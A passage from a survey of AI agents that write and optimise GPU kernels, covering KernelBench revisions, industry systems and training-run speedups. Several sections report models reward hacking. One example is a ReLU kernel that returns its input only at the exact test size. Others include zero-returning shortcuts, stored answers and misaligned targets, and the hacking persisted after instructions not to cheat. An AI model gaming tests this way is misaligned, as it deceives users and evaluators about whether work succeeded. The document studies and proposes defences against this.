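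Stanford also repaired the tasks. Some had finished within microseconds, so the lab enlarged the inputs to make most tasks in Levels 1 and 2 take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97. Where operations cancelled each other out, the lab rearranged them so that the answer depended on the input. It also added an option, off by default, to draw test inputs from a wider range of distributions. Even with these checks, the lab advised researchers to inspect high-scoring kernels by hand.

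### KernelBench-Verified

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept Stanford's tasks but made the baseline faster and the correctness check stricter. Most of the team worked at Meta, and two were at Stanford.

The faster baseline uses TF32, a format that NVIDIA introduced with the A100. With TF32, the chip rounds 32-bit numbers to about three significant digits before multiplying them, which lets it use its tensor cores. This can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast, and a PyTorch user can turn on TF32 with one line of code. Earlier KernelBench tests left it off, so a generated program could turn it on, call cuBLAS and appear far faster than PyTorch.

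To check correctness, the researchers ran each kernel on the original test inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01, and −1. A kernel had to pass all four tests, with a tolerance of 0.001. The researchers kept the input sizes the same because writing code for a known size is a legitimate way to make it faster.

The researchers tested seven models in May 2026 on H200 GPUs, which have faster memory than the H100. Each model wrote five separate kernels per task without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. The table shows each model's geometric mean speedup over uncompiled PyTorch on the tasks for which it wrote a correct kernel. The last column shows the share of all tasks on which the model beat PyTorch.

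| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels | Beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90x | 0.85x | 0.92x | 0.88x | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84x | 0.73x | 0.86x | 0.80x | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58x | 0.57x | 0.77x | 0.61x | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53x | 0.62x | 0.63x | 0.60x | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46x | 0.60x | 0.80x | 0.57x | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28x | 0.65x | 0.76x | 0.48x | 42.9% |
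| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32x | 0.62x | 0.59x | 0.47x | 40.9% |

No model averaged more than 1x at any level. GPT-5.5 would have averaged 1.43x under the usual rules.

GPT-5.5's kernels could still be useful despite an average speedup below 1x, because they beat PyTorch on about half the tasks and a user could keep PyTorch's code for the rest. If Zhang and colleagues had counted every slowdown as 1x, as METR did, GPT-5.5's average would have been above 1x.

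The averages also leave out failed tasks, so a model's average speedup can rise when it fails more of them. When the researchers tightened the tolerance to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 kernels fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x because many of the kernels that dropped out had been slow.

The researchers also found that GPT-5.5's kernel had higher peak memory use than PyTorch on 28% of tasks. Such a kernel can run well on its own but be unusable in a large model that already fills most of the GPU's memory.

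### The 374-fold ReLU

The largest speedup in the study came from ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test input was a matrix of 4,096 × 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. None was negative, so the correct output was the same as the input. If the input had exactly those dimensions, GPT-5.5's program returned it unchanged, for a speedup of 374x. For any other size, it ran an ordinary kernel that computed ReLU correctly.

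The check with negated inputs exposed the shortcut. A test that varied only the size would have missed it, because the program would have switched to the correct kernel.

This is better evidence of deliberate reward hacking than anything in Sakana's archive. The prompt included the code that generated the test inputs, so GPT-5.5 could see that they would all be positive. The program used the shortcut only when the matrix was exactly the size used in the test, which a simple programming error is unlikely to cause.

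Checking the speedup against the hardware's limits would also have caught it. The matrix contains about 1.6 billion four-byte numbers. Reading them and writing the result moves 12.9 billion bytes, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on an H200. If PyTorch needed 7 milliseconds, roughly what Stanford measured on an H100, a 374x speedup would mean finishing in 0.02 milliseconds.

The geometric mean reduces the effect of one such result but does not remove it. Compared with a speedup of 1x on the same task, the ReLU result alone raises the average of 100 tasks by about 6%. Zhang and colleagues also excluded three Level 2 tasks whose answer is always zero. One of them reduces each row to its largest number and then subtracts the row's average, which is now that same number. GPT-5.5 had recognised all three and returned zeros, for speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x. Together these would have raised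 the Level 2 average by about 14%.

### How much was hacking, and how much was the baseline?

Zhang and colleagues applied the two changes separately. For GPT-5.5 on Level 1, the stricter correctness check lowered the average speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the TF32 baseline then lowered it to 0.90x. On Level 2, the baseline lowered the average from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the correctness check lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85x.

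The difference comes from the kinds of task in each level. TF32 speeds up matrix multiplications and convolutions, which take most of the time in Level 2. Level 1 includes many simple functions like ReLU, where TF32 has no effect and a shortcut is easy to find.

Some kernels that failed the stricter check contained honest mistakes. In one, GPT-5.5 used the unstable variance formula that also affected Stanford's layer normalisation kernel. The kernel's errors were tiny on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the researchers multiplied the inputs by 3. The hacking that this check can detect therefore accounts for at most the drop from 1.37x to 1.17x.

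The new baseline may be too harsh. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises programs that leave matrix multiplication to cuBLAS. In one Level 2 task, a matrix multiplication is followed by four small operations, which GPT-5.5 merged into one kernel. They estimate that PyTorch spent 0.8 milliseconds on the multiplication and 0.15 on the rest. GPT-5.5's program ran at 0.21 times the baseline's speed, or about 4.5 milliseconds by these figures.

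They explain that the multiplication took most of the time, so fusion could save little. But that would give a speedup of about 1x, not 0.21x. More likely, PyTorch's multiplication used TF32 and the one in GPT-5.5's program did not. A user who turned on TF32 would want both multiplications to use it.

A second experiment avoids this problem by repeating the test with BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses tensor cores automatically. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.90x on Level 1, 1.63x on Level 2 and 1.12x on Level 3. Five of the seven models averaged more than 1x on Level 2. A program built on the same idea as the one that had run at 0.21x reached 1.70x. Fusion also matters more in this experiment, because multiplication takes half as long in BF16 as in TF32, so the small operations make up more of the total time.

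The BF16 results are more relevant to language models, which mostly use 16-bit or smaller formats. They show that the tested models could beat PyTorch in at least some cases. However, GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks in BF16, compared with 99% in the 32-bit test. The PyTorch baseline was also uncompiled, and PyTorch's compiler can do much of the same fusion automatically.

### What the stricter test missed

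After both changes, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to check the kernels' code for reward hacking, and both flagged the same six. The researchers checked these by hand and concluded that four were hacks and the other two were just written for a fixed size.

One of the four, written by Kimi K2.6, reached an 8.3x speedup on a task that multiplies a large table of predictions by a list of targets and averages the result. The kernel matched the targets to rows instead of columns. The targets were randomly 1 or −1, so about half the products were wrong. The evaluator checked only the average, which came out nearly the same because it covered a billion random entries.

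Another case is harder to classify. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for cumulative products, in which each output is the product of all the inputs so far. After about 150 numbers between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for the computer to represent and turns into zero. The kernel stopped there and left the remaining outputs at zero, which made it 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Both judges called this a hack, but the outputs are correct for any finite inputs, since zero times any finite number is zero. The timing was misleading because the kernel loses its speed advantage when the product does not reach zero.

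More than four kernels were probably faulty. Claude alone flagged eight more, which used wrong algebra for one type of convolution but stayed within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over unusual cases such as invalid numbers. When the researchers removed the test inputs and settings from the prompt and asked for new kernels, the new ones did not contain the four hacks.

Many of the remaining speedups were sound. GPT-5.5's kernel for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch's version and used about half the memory. PyTorch computed the function in seven steps, reading and writing the whole list each time, while the new kernel did everything in one pass.

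### NVIDIA's agents and their speed limits

In March 2026, Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA tested agents on 59 KernelBench tasks that resemble the computations in current language models. The agents had up to 40 attempts per task on an H100, and could revise the kernel after seeing compiler errors, test results and timings from each attempt.

The researchers gave some agents two extra tools. The first was μCUTLASS, a small language for describing kernels. A typical program has 10 to 20 lines that name the main choices, such as tile size, number format and which operations to fuse. A compiler rejects impossible combinations and turns the rest into low-level code based on CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source kernel library. The second was an estimate of the shortest possible running time, which let the agent try bolder ideas when far from that limit and smaller changes when close.

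| Agent's tools | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level code only | 0.40x | 0.86x | 2.04x |
| μCUTLASS | 1.27x | 1.69x | 2.85x |
| μCUTLASS and the time limit | 1.56x | 2.07x | 2.79x |

GPT-5 with both tools performed about as well as the stronger GPT-5.2 without them. μCUTLASS probably helped the weakest model most because that model's main difficulty was writing valid low-level code. Adding the time limit to μCUTLASS did not help GPT-5.2.

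The estimate, often called the speed of light, is the same kind of hardware limit that Stanford calculated for a matrix multiplication. The researchers also used it to catch hacking, by rejecting any kernel that ran more than 10% faster than the limit. The limit must be based on the fastest number format that the agent may use. These agents could convert 32-bit inputs to 16-bit numbers, so with a limit based on 32-bit arithmetic, the researchers would have rejected legitimate kernels.

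This check rarely found anything, because most shortcuts didn't make a kernel impossibly fast. Leaving out one small step, for example, can speed up a kernel while keeping its speed plausible. The researchers therefore added two more checks. A language model compared each kernel's code with a description of its intended work, and another program looked for attempts that ran only library kernels.

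Without these filters, GPT-5.2's average speedup with μCUTLASS would have been 5.34x instead of 2.85x. GPT-5-mini's would have been 2.28x instead of 1.27x, mainly because of programs that only called PyTorch. Hari and colleagues excluded those programs because they wanted to measure kernel writing, but they note that the programs work, so a user who cares only about speed could keep them.

The kinds of hacking varied by model. GPT-5.2 often returned a fixed or stored answer, while the weaker models rarely did. The reviewer flagged this hack in GPT-5.2's work at least 104 times in every setup. Once an agent had found a shortcut, it tended to keep using it in later attempts.

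Telling the agents not to cheat did not solve the problem. The researchers repeated the GPT-5-mini experiments with instructions not to hack or rely on PyTorch alone. In the setup with only μCUTLASS, attempts that used just PyTorch fell from 345 to 51, but other hacks rose from 50 to 95.

Hari and colleagues also audited Sakana's public archive. For each of their 59 tasks, a language model reviewed the kernels that Sakana had marked as correct, starting with the fastest and continuing until it accepted one. Two tasks had no kernel marked correct. For the other 57, the model reviewed 450 kernels and rejected nearly 400, finding an acceptable one for 52 tasks. The accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13x, based on Sakana's timings because the researchers did not rerun the kernels.

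### Why the Meta and NVIDIA results differ

The two studies measured different things, so GPT-5.2's average of 2.79x in NVIDIA's study can't be compared directly with the 0.88x for GPT-5.5, a newer model, in Meta's. Meta gave each model five independent tries, while NVIDIA's agents had 40 and could learn from each failure. NVIDIA also used only 59 of the 250 tasks, and let its agents use 16-bit arithmetic while comparing their kernels with a 32-bit program.

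The baseline may explain another part of the gap. PyTorch does not use TF32 for matrix multiplication unless the user enables it. If NVIDIA kept that default, some of its agents' gains would disappear when measured against Meta's baseline.

The Meta result is therefore a fair guide to what a single prompt produced in the spring of 2026, and the NVIDIA result shows what a longer search could add. Neither result measures the speedup of a whole language model. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* provides some evidence that search helps against a harder baseline. In that paper, an agent from the company Makora beat compiled PyTorch on 72.9% of the tasks in an extended version of KernelBench, with a geometric mean speedup of 2.12x.

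Longer searches can also produce a larger share of gains that don't carry over to hidden tests. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, gave agents one set of tests to optimise against and kept another hidden. On KernelBench, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the visible score but not the hidden one. Across the experiments, that share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

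The study counts all such cases as reward hacking, even where the agent may have just tuned its code too closely to the visible tests. This definition is much broader than the one used for Meta's count of four hacks in 453 kernels. Asking the agent to criticise its own work cut the KernelBench figure by 17 to 19 percentage points in some settings, but hacking increased in others.

### Defences during training

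Reward hacking does more damage in reinforcement learning than in a search, where a false speedup spoils one result. Rewarding a false speedup during training makes the model more likely to use the same trick on other tasks.

In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this with AutoTriton, an earlier model trained to write kernels in Triton. Its programs passed the usual correctness tests on 87% of Level 1 tasks. When the researchers also required the Triton code to do the main work itself, the figure fell to 57%. On Level 2 it fell from 94% to 1%, because nearly all the programs left the hard part to PyTorch. AutoTriton and another specialised model, KernelLLM, produced more of these invalid programs than the general models they were built from, apparently because training with weak checks had taught them to leave the hard part to PyTorch.

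When training their own model, Woo and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed two additional checks. First, a fixed set of rules checked that the program contained a Triton kernel, called it, and did not use PyTorch operations to do the kernel's work. A large language model then judged whether the kernel performed the task. Under the strict test, the trained model's score fell only from 81% to 78% on Level 1, but from 77% to 23% on Level 2, so the checks had not solved the problem on harder tasks.

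Makora used a similar pair of defences when it trained GPT-5. A program traced every function the generated code referred to, starting from its entry point, and the reward was zero if the trace never reached a custom kernel. This check catches a kernel that is written but never used. It misses one that runs and only adds zero, so Makora also had GPT-5 judge the code using a list of known hacks. Using the same model as the judge is a weakness, since it may overlook the same tricks as the model being trained.

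The shape of the reward can help too. Tehrani and colleagues scored a correct kernel as follows:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − speedup))

Makora's formula gives a kernel 0.55 if it is as fast as compiled PyTorch, 0.77 if it is twice as fast, and never more than 1. Under Kevin's formula, which adds 0.3 to the speedup, the 374x ReLU would have scored 374.3, far more than any legitimate kernel. Under Makora's, it would score barely more than a kernel with a 5x speedup. Woo and colleagues similarly ignored any speedup beyond 2x. A cap removes the extra incentive to find an enormous false speedup, though a false result can still earn the full reward.

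After training, GPT-5 wrote correct kernels on 77.0% of tasks in a single attempt, up from 43.7%. The share that beat compiled PyTorch rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%, and the average speedup rose from 0.73x to 0.81x. The researchers had set the reward to favour correctness over speed.

### Checking a claimed speedup

These steps run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Calculate the minimum time from the number of operations and bytes, using the fastest number format allowed. Reject any kernel that beats it by more than measurement error.
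2. Read the code and record which kernels the GPU runs. Confirm that the new kernel does the main work and that the program uses its output.
3. Test it on negative, very large and very small numbers that the model has not seen, at every size the user needs. Clear old answers from memory first, and run the same input more than once. Repetition is what exposed the 104x kernel reported by Wafer.
4. Give both programs the same number format and compiler settings, then compare the kernel with the fastest standard alternative. The AI company Turing makes this a condition of a credible result. It usually means testing against both compiled PyTorch and the chip maker's library.
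5. Keep the timer out of the agent's control and wait for all streams to finish. In AMD's *AgentKernelArena*, a benchmark for coding agents, the agent only edits the kernel and a separate evaluator does all the measuring.
6. Put the kernel into the complete model and measure speed and accuracy again. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) does this by timing the first token and each later one in a real serving system, with the timer running as a separate process.

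## 2025 to 2026: AI-written kernels in commercial use

KernelBench tests one kernel at a time, at a fixed size, and most published results on it come from NVIDIA GPUs. A company that serves AI models to the public needs kernels for every operation in those models, at sizes that change between requests, and often for several makes of chip. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Meta, NVIDIA, Databricks and Together AI described agents that write kernels for such models. They reported gains from 0.4% to 17-fold, and much of that range reflects the quality of each company's baseline code.

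### KernelEvolve and Meta's three kinds of chip

Meta chooses which ads to show by passing candidates through a series of models. Simple models narrow millions of candidates to thousands, and slower, more accurate ones rank the last few hundred. *KernelEvolve* (2026), which Meta first published in December 2025, reports that more than 1,500 of these models make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day. The models run on NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own chip, MTIA. Meta mixes suppliers to reduce costs and avoid depending on one vendor, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026).

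Kernels are hard to move between these chips because each chip arranges its fast memory differently. A tile size that suits one may not suit another, and a new generation from the same maker can require kernels with a different structure. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations just to prepare their input data, and Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip. At that rate, 200 kernels for three types of chip would take one engineer 23 to 92 years, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

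A missing kernel can do more harm than a slow one. The data-preparation operations, such as sorting numbers into ranges, involve little arithmetic, but if even one of them has no kernel for MTIA, the model can't run entirely on that chip. Meta then has to prepare the data on separate servers with ordinary processors. In one production model, 99% of requests finished within 97 milliseconds when it used such servers, and within 61 milliseconds when the machine that sent the request prepared the data itself. The system has less than 100 milliseconds to choose an ad, and the extra network traffic took 10 to 20 of them.

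KernelEvolve starts from a description of the operation and searches for a fast kernel:

1. The system keeps a graph of the kernels it has tried. A selection rule picks which ones to build on.
2. It looks up information about the chip and about whatever happened when the earlier kernel ran, and adds this to the prompt.
3. A language model writes a new kernel, in Triton or a lower-level language. Meta uses one general step for all new kernels, because the prompt already changes with the test results.
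4. The evaluator checks the kernel's output, measures its speed and records where the time went.
5. The search continues until a stopping rule ends it.

The lookup in step 2 is especially important for MTIA because the chip is proprietary, so language models were not trained on any code for it. Meta put the chip's rules and limits into a permanent knowledge base, and the system retrieves the parts relevant to the kernel it is writing. Triton also helps, because Meta's compilers can translate a Triton program for all three types of chip. The translated program will run, but KernelEvolve still has to find a version that runs fast on each.

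The system solved all 250 KernelBench tasks. It also wrote correct kernels for 160 standard PyTorch operations on each of three platforms, 480 in all. These results measure correctness, which determines whether Meta can run a model on a new chip at all. Meta says writing a kernel now takes hours instead of weeks.

Meta reports speedups of up to 17x over PyTorch in its production work. Its case studies include convolutions, data preparation on MTIA, and fused kernels for the ranking models WuKong and InterFormer.

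Speedups for whole models are more useful than speedups for single kernels, which must be discounted under Amdahl's law because a kernel takes up only part of the running time. The newsletter writer maderix relays Meta's whole-model figures in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*. KernelEvolve raised the inference throughput of advertising models on NVIDIA GPUs by 60%, and training throughput on MTIA by at least 25%. The same work would therefore need 37.5% less chip time for inference and at least 20% less for training. If those savings apply to a large part of Meta's advertising work, they are worth far more than the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training, though Google's engineers had probably left less room for improvement.

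### AVO: an agent in place of the mutation step

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA tested AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) on attention, one of the hardest targets for an agent on NVIDIA GPUs. Engineers had already spent months adapting both cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 to Blackwell, the GPU generation that includes the B200.

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a fixed program picks earlier candidates, asks a language model for a new one and sends it to the evaluator. The model cannot try out an idea before submitting it. AVO hands the whole step to a coding agent:

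new kernel = Agent(earlier kernels and their scores, reference documents, evaluator)

The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, chose which earlier kernels to study, what to change and when to test. It could fix a failed attempt and rerun the evaluator any number of times. AVO saved a new version only if it passed the correctness test and was at least as fast as the best one so far. When the agent stalled or kept making edits that brought no improvement, a supervising mechanism reviewed the whole history and suggested new directions.

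The agent worked for seven days without human help, exploring more than 500 ideas and saving 40 versions. Its reference documents included the source code of FlashAttention-4, so it could build on the experts' design.

The benchmark measured how fast a B200 processes a prompt, using 16-bit numbers. For causal attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, the final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. For non-causal attention, it was 1.8% to 2.4% faster than cuDNN on longer texts, and the differences on shorter texts were within measurement noise. The agent then took 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several queries share the same keys and values. That version was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN and up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4.

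Some of the improvement came from how the kernel allocates registers, the fast storage that holds the numbers a thread is working on. In an attention kernel for Blackwell, some groups of threads multiply matrices, some turn scores into softmax weights, and others rescale the running output whenever a new tile contains a higher score than any before it. All of them share a fixed supply of registers. If a group has too few, it has to move numbers to slower memory and back, which can delay the other groups because they pass work to one another. Giving a group more than it needs wastes registers that another could use. The best division depends on how the rest of the kernel works, so it helps if an agent can measure each attempt instead of guessing.

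A gain of a few percent over cuDNN is impressive engineering, but it only slightly reduces a model's total running time. If attention took 20% of that time, an attention kernel that was 3.5% faster would save about 0.7% of the total.

The same agent did far better on Gated DeltaNet, an operation that experts had tuned less. Gated DeltaNet is a newer alternative to ordinary attention. It keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens and updates it with each new token, instead of comparing the new token with all earlier ones. AVO's kernel for it ran up to 4.1 times as fast as the one in Flash Linear Attention, an open-source library.

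Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with three earlier kinds of language-model search, giving each the same hardware and time. AVO did about 31% better than the best of them, which suggests that the agent's freedom to test and revise explains part of its success.

### Databricks: a separate kernel for each shape

Databricks, a data and AI company, also set out to speed up Gated DeltaNet. *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (Li, Khudia and Jin, September 2026) describes Proteus, a system the company used to write kernels for parts of Qwen 3.5 122B, a large open model, on the B200. Individual kernels ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best available in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models.

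Proteus gains speed by using kernels specialised for particular matrix shapes. One dimension of a matrix multiplication is fixed by the model, while another varies with the number of tokens the chip is processing. A general kernel has to handle every combination. With an agent writing the kernels, it becomes practical for a company to have a separate one for each common shape and choose among them as requests arrive.

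One example is a Gated DeltaNet kernel whose existing version took 25 microseconds. The agent's first version gave correct answers but was slower, and Proteus kept it as a starting point. The search then split into separate paths for different shapes. By the 12th candidate, it had reached a 1.5x speedup for a single request. The 30th candidate had the shortest running time, 18 microseconds, and the 36th had the best speedup, 1.6x for four requests at once. Later attempts to rewrite the kernel in C++ ran into build failures, and the run ended when it used up its allowed attempts. The best speedup was below the 1.8x to 5.2x that the company reports for its kernels overall.

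Li and colleagues found that checking candidate kernels was harder than writing them. One candidate looked fast because it reused compiled code left over from an earlier attempt. Another looked fast because it recorded a batch of GPU commands and replayed them as one unit, while the baseline sent each command separately. Proteus now clears leftover code, times the candidate and the baseline the same way, times the winners again and tests them on input sizes the agent has not seen. It also flags speedups that exceed the chip's physical limits, such as those above 100x.

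The speedups are for single kernels. If the specialised kernels took 30% of the model's running time, a 1.8x speedup would cut the total by 13% and a 5.2x speedup would cut it by 24%. Databricks' account does not give a speedup for the whole model, and it does not mention production use or a human approval step.

### Together AI's compiler and the AMD baseline

Together AI, which runs open models for customers, does require an engineer to approve every AI-written kernel change before it goes into service. This applies however well the new code performs in tests, because a faulty kernel could bring the service down. The company's Together Compiler, launched on 4 November 2026, uses agents to rewrite and fuse the kernels in a model's forward pass. Cross (2026), in *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI*, reports that one run tests hundreds of options and that the company says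 it can speed up a new open model within 24 hours of its release. Together AI has not published how its engineers review the changes.

The best-known figure from the launch, up to 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU on AMD's MI355X data-centre chip, comes from Together AI's own benchmarks. Cross's report does not name the baseline.

That omission matters because software for the MI355X has been improving very quickly without this compiler. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that updates to vLLM raised throughput for one large open model 7.7x on the same chip between 1 and 26 March 2026. Even then, the AMD chip reached only about 67% of the B200's throughput. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports a gain of up to 19x in three months for another model. vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) reports smaller gains for a third model, MiniMax M3. Its throughput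 rose to 3.14 times the release-day level with 32 simultaneous requests, and to 2.09 times with 128.

A 3.7x gain over software from a model's first day might therefore be no better than what vLLM's developers would achieve in a few months, though the same gain over software they had already tuned would be remarkable. Agents may also have contributed to some of the ordinary updates. In the interview *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents* (Bronsdon, 2026), AMD's Anush Elangovan describes how agents profile programs and tune kernels for the company's chips.

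Together AI's speedup on the B200 is smaller, at 1.28x, but easier to interpret because it is for a whole model and is measured against code that specialists had written for the same purpose. The company's engineers had spent months writing a megakernel, a single kernel that runs a model's entire forward pass and so avoids the pauses between kernels. The megakernel ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, at 1,649 tokens a second. The agents' code reached 2,118, according to Together AI's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*.

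### Where the gains are largest

The table sets the main results beside their baselines.

| System | Work and chip | Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVO | Causal attention, NVIDIA | cuDNN | 1.004x to 1.035x |
| AVO | Causal attention, NVIDIA | FlashAttention-4 | 1.05x to 1.105x |
| AVO | Gated DeltaNet, NVIDIA | Flash Linear Attention | Up to 4.1x |
| Proteus | Parts of Qwen 3.5, NVIDIA | Best kernels in vLLM | 1.8x to 5.2x |
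| Together Compiler | Whole small model, NVIDIA | Hand-written megakernel | 1.28x |
| Together Compiler | Whole models, AMD | Not stated | Up to 3.7x |
| KernelEvolve | Production kernels, several chips | PyTorch | Up to 17x |

Agents seem to improve kernels most where people have done the least work on them, but these companies used different models, search budgets and measurements, and each chose which results to publish. *JAXBench* (Tschand, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, Harvard and Berkeley, allows a fairer test. It tests language models on 50 tasks on one type of chip, Google's TPU v6e, and includes kernels hand-written by experts for eight of them. The baseline was Google's XLA compiler, and the researchers chose problem sizes large enough to keep the chip busy so that the compiler would be hard to beat.

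The expert kernels' speedup over XLA depended on the operation. They were no faster at plain matrix multiplication. One such task, with matrices from Llama 3.1 70B, already ran at about 79% of the chip's peak speed under XLA, so even a perfect kernel could be only 1.27 times as fast. The expert kernels were 3.5 times as fast as XLA on standard attention and 16.3 times as fast on ragged paged attention, which processes requests of different lengths together and keeps their keys and values in scattered blocks of memory. The speed of ragged paged attention is limited mainly by how fast data moves to and from memory, and the expert kernel avoided a great deal of unnecessary data movement.

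The best AI method in the study was Autocomp, an open-source search program, using Google's small Gemini 3 Flash model. Its kernels averaged a 1.36x speedup over XLA across all 50 tasks, with failures and slowdowns counted as 1x. On the eight tasks with expert kernels, it averaged 1.60x and the experts averaged 2.08x. It fell behind mainly on paged and ragged attention, where the experts' gains show that XLA left much room for improvement. A small model may have too little information about such unusual operations to match those gains.

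The evidence is less clear for chips than for operations. With the same agent, AVO's gains rose from a few percent on standard attention to 4.1x on Gated DeltaNet. But Meta reported a larger throughput gain on NVIDIA GPUs (60%) than on MTIA (25%). These figures aren't directly comparable, since one is for inference and the other for training, but large gains are clearly still possible on well-supported hardware. NVIDIA's libraries are strongest on standard operations and cannot contain a tuned kernel for every combination of steps in every company's models.

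*KForge* (2026) uses two agents, one to write kernels and one to analyse their performance, on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Apple. On NVIDIA's B200, they made OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b run faster than it did with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own library for serving language models. On the Intel Arc B580, they wrote kernels that had no comparable hand-tuned version to measure against, so a speedup there means little. The more important result is that the chip can run the model with reasonable efficiency at all.

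### Will agents replace compilers?

Compilers exist partly because people cannot manage every detail of a chip by hand, but some researchers think that agents can. In *Retire the Abstractions*, Sul and Ré (2026) predict the end of specialised GPU programming languages, including their own. The two Stanford researchers had built a software layer to make megakernels manageable, but still spent a couple of months fixing errors in how the threads coordinated. A year later they deleted the layer and used agents working directly on the low-level code to write a more complicated megakernel for a mixture-of-experts model.

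NVIDIA's experiments with the small language μCUTLASS partly fit this prediction. GPT-5.2, the strongest model, benefited least from the language but still wrote faster kernels with it.

The developers of TVM, the compiler that used a learned cost model in 2018, disagree about compilers as a whole, but they accept that the usual design has limits. In June 2026 they launched TIRx, a new low-level language, and argued that compilers that hide the hardware work best for mature kernels on mature chips, and less well for the newest ones (Apache TVM, 2026). TIRx leaves the main hardware decisions visible in the code, and the developers intend it for agents as well as human experts.

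In November, TVM's developers argued that agents still need a compiler, but for a new reason (quoted in Barber, 2026, *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*). Optimizing a kernel is a search in which every attempt takes time and money, and without shared tools each agent would have to rebuild the same machinery for analysing programs. The developers are therefore building checkers for faulty memory access and badly coordinated threads. They have also defined the compiler's internal representation of a program in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that checking a kernel takes little time or money. They write that in future "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", only the parts that understand and verify programs.

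Together AI's engineers, by contrast, found that agents produced faster solutions when given a model's full source code than when given a simplified internal representation of its program. They had expected the reverse. The agents spent about 20% of their time reading the source code, but even an extended version of PyTorch's compiler representation could not express some of their changes. Together's system still uses a traditional compiler technique before the agents start work, ranking ways of dividing a model among chips with a cost model.

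TVM's developers and Together disagree less than it appears, because the developers mainly defend compilers as a way to check code, while Together objects that a compiler's representation restricts how agents write it. The case for checking seems stronger after the failures at Sakana and elsewhere, since a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try, while a proof can cover all of them. Companies would still need careful timing, because a proof of correctness doesn't show how fast the code runs.

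Barber, who works on the Triton compiler at Meta, thinks compilers are breaking up into separate tools. For example, OpenAI used its Codex agent to remove some of Triton's automatic optimizations. One of these replaced a multiplication followed by an addition with a single instruction. That instruction rounds once instead of twice, so the result could change slightly without the programmer asking for it. OpenAI removed the automatic step and had the instruction written explicitly into its kernels that relied on it. This makes the effect of each edit more predictable, which helps an agent searching for faster code.

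How much help to give an agent is also unsettled. Together's agents achieved 25% to 31% less speedup in the same time when they had a library of background knowledge. Strategies written by experts did worse than the simple instruction that Barber uses as his title. On TPUs, by contrast, Tschand and colleagues found that selected documentation raised the share of correct kernels from 5.8% to 37.3%, and Meta built its knowledge base because models lacked information about MTIA. Documentation probably helps when it contains facts missing from the model's training, and otherwise takes up time and attention. The right amount of help also depends on the strength of the model. Barber notes that the aids that failed at Together resemble best practices from six months earlier.

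## 2025 to 2026: AI agents that shorten whole training runs

A faster kernel speeds up part of a training run, but the same model still trains on the same text in the same number of steps. An agent that can edit the whole training program can also change the model's design, the order of the data, and how far each step moves the parameters. Researchers measure such agents by the time or computation a model needs to reach a fixed quality. This measurement covers the whole run, so the gain doesn't need to be reduced under Amdahl's law. The public tests use very small models because a search needs many runs and a large run costs millions of dollars.

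### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The starting point is the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, which has 124 million parameters. The clock stops when the model's loss on unseen web text reaches 3.28. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 means the model typically gave the right token about a 1 in 27 chance.

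In an April note, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors since May 2024. Together they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. Each record comes with its code and a description, so the contest also documents how much people achieved and in what order.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns part of that history into 19 tasks for agents. The agent starts with the training script of one record and tries to match the next, with or without hints. The hints come in three formats, ranging from pseudocode to a description written like a research paper. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers. If people had cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent's version took nine, the agent would score 50%.

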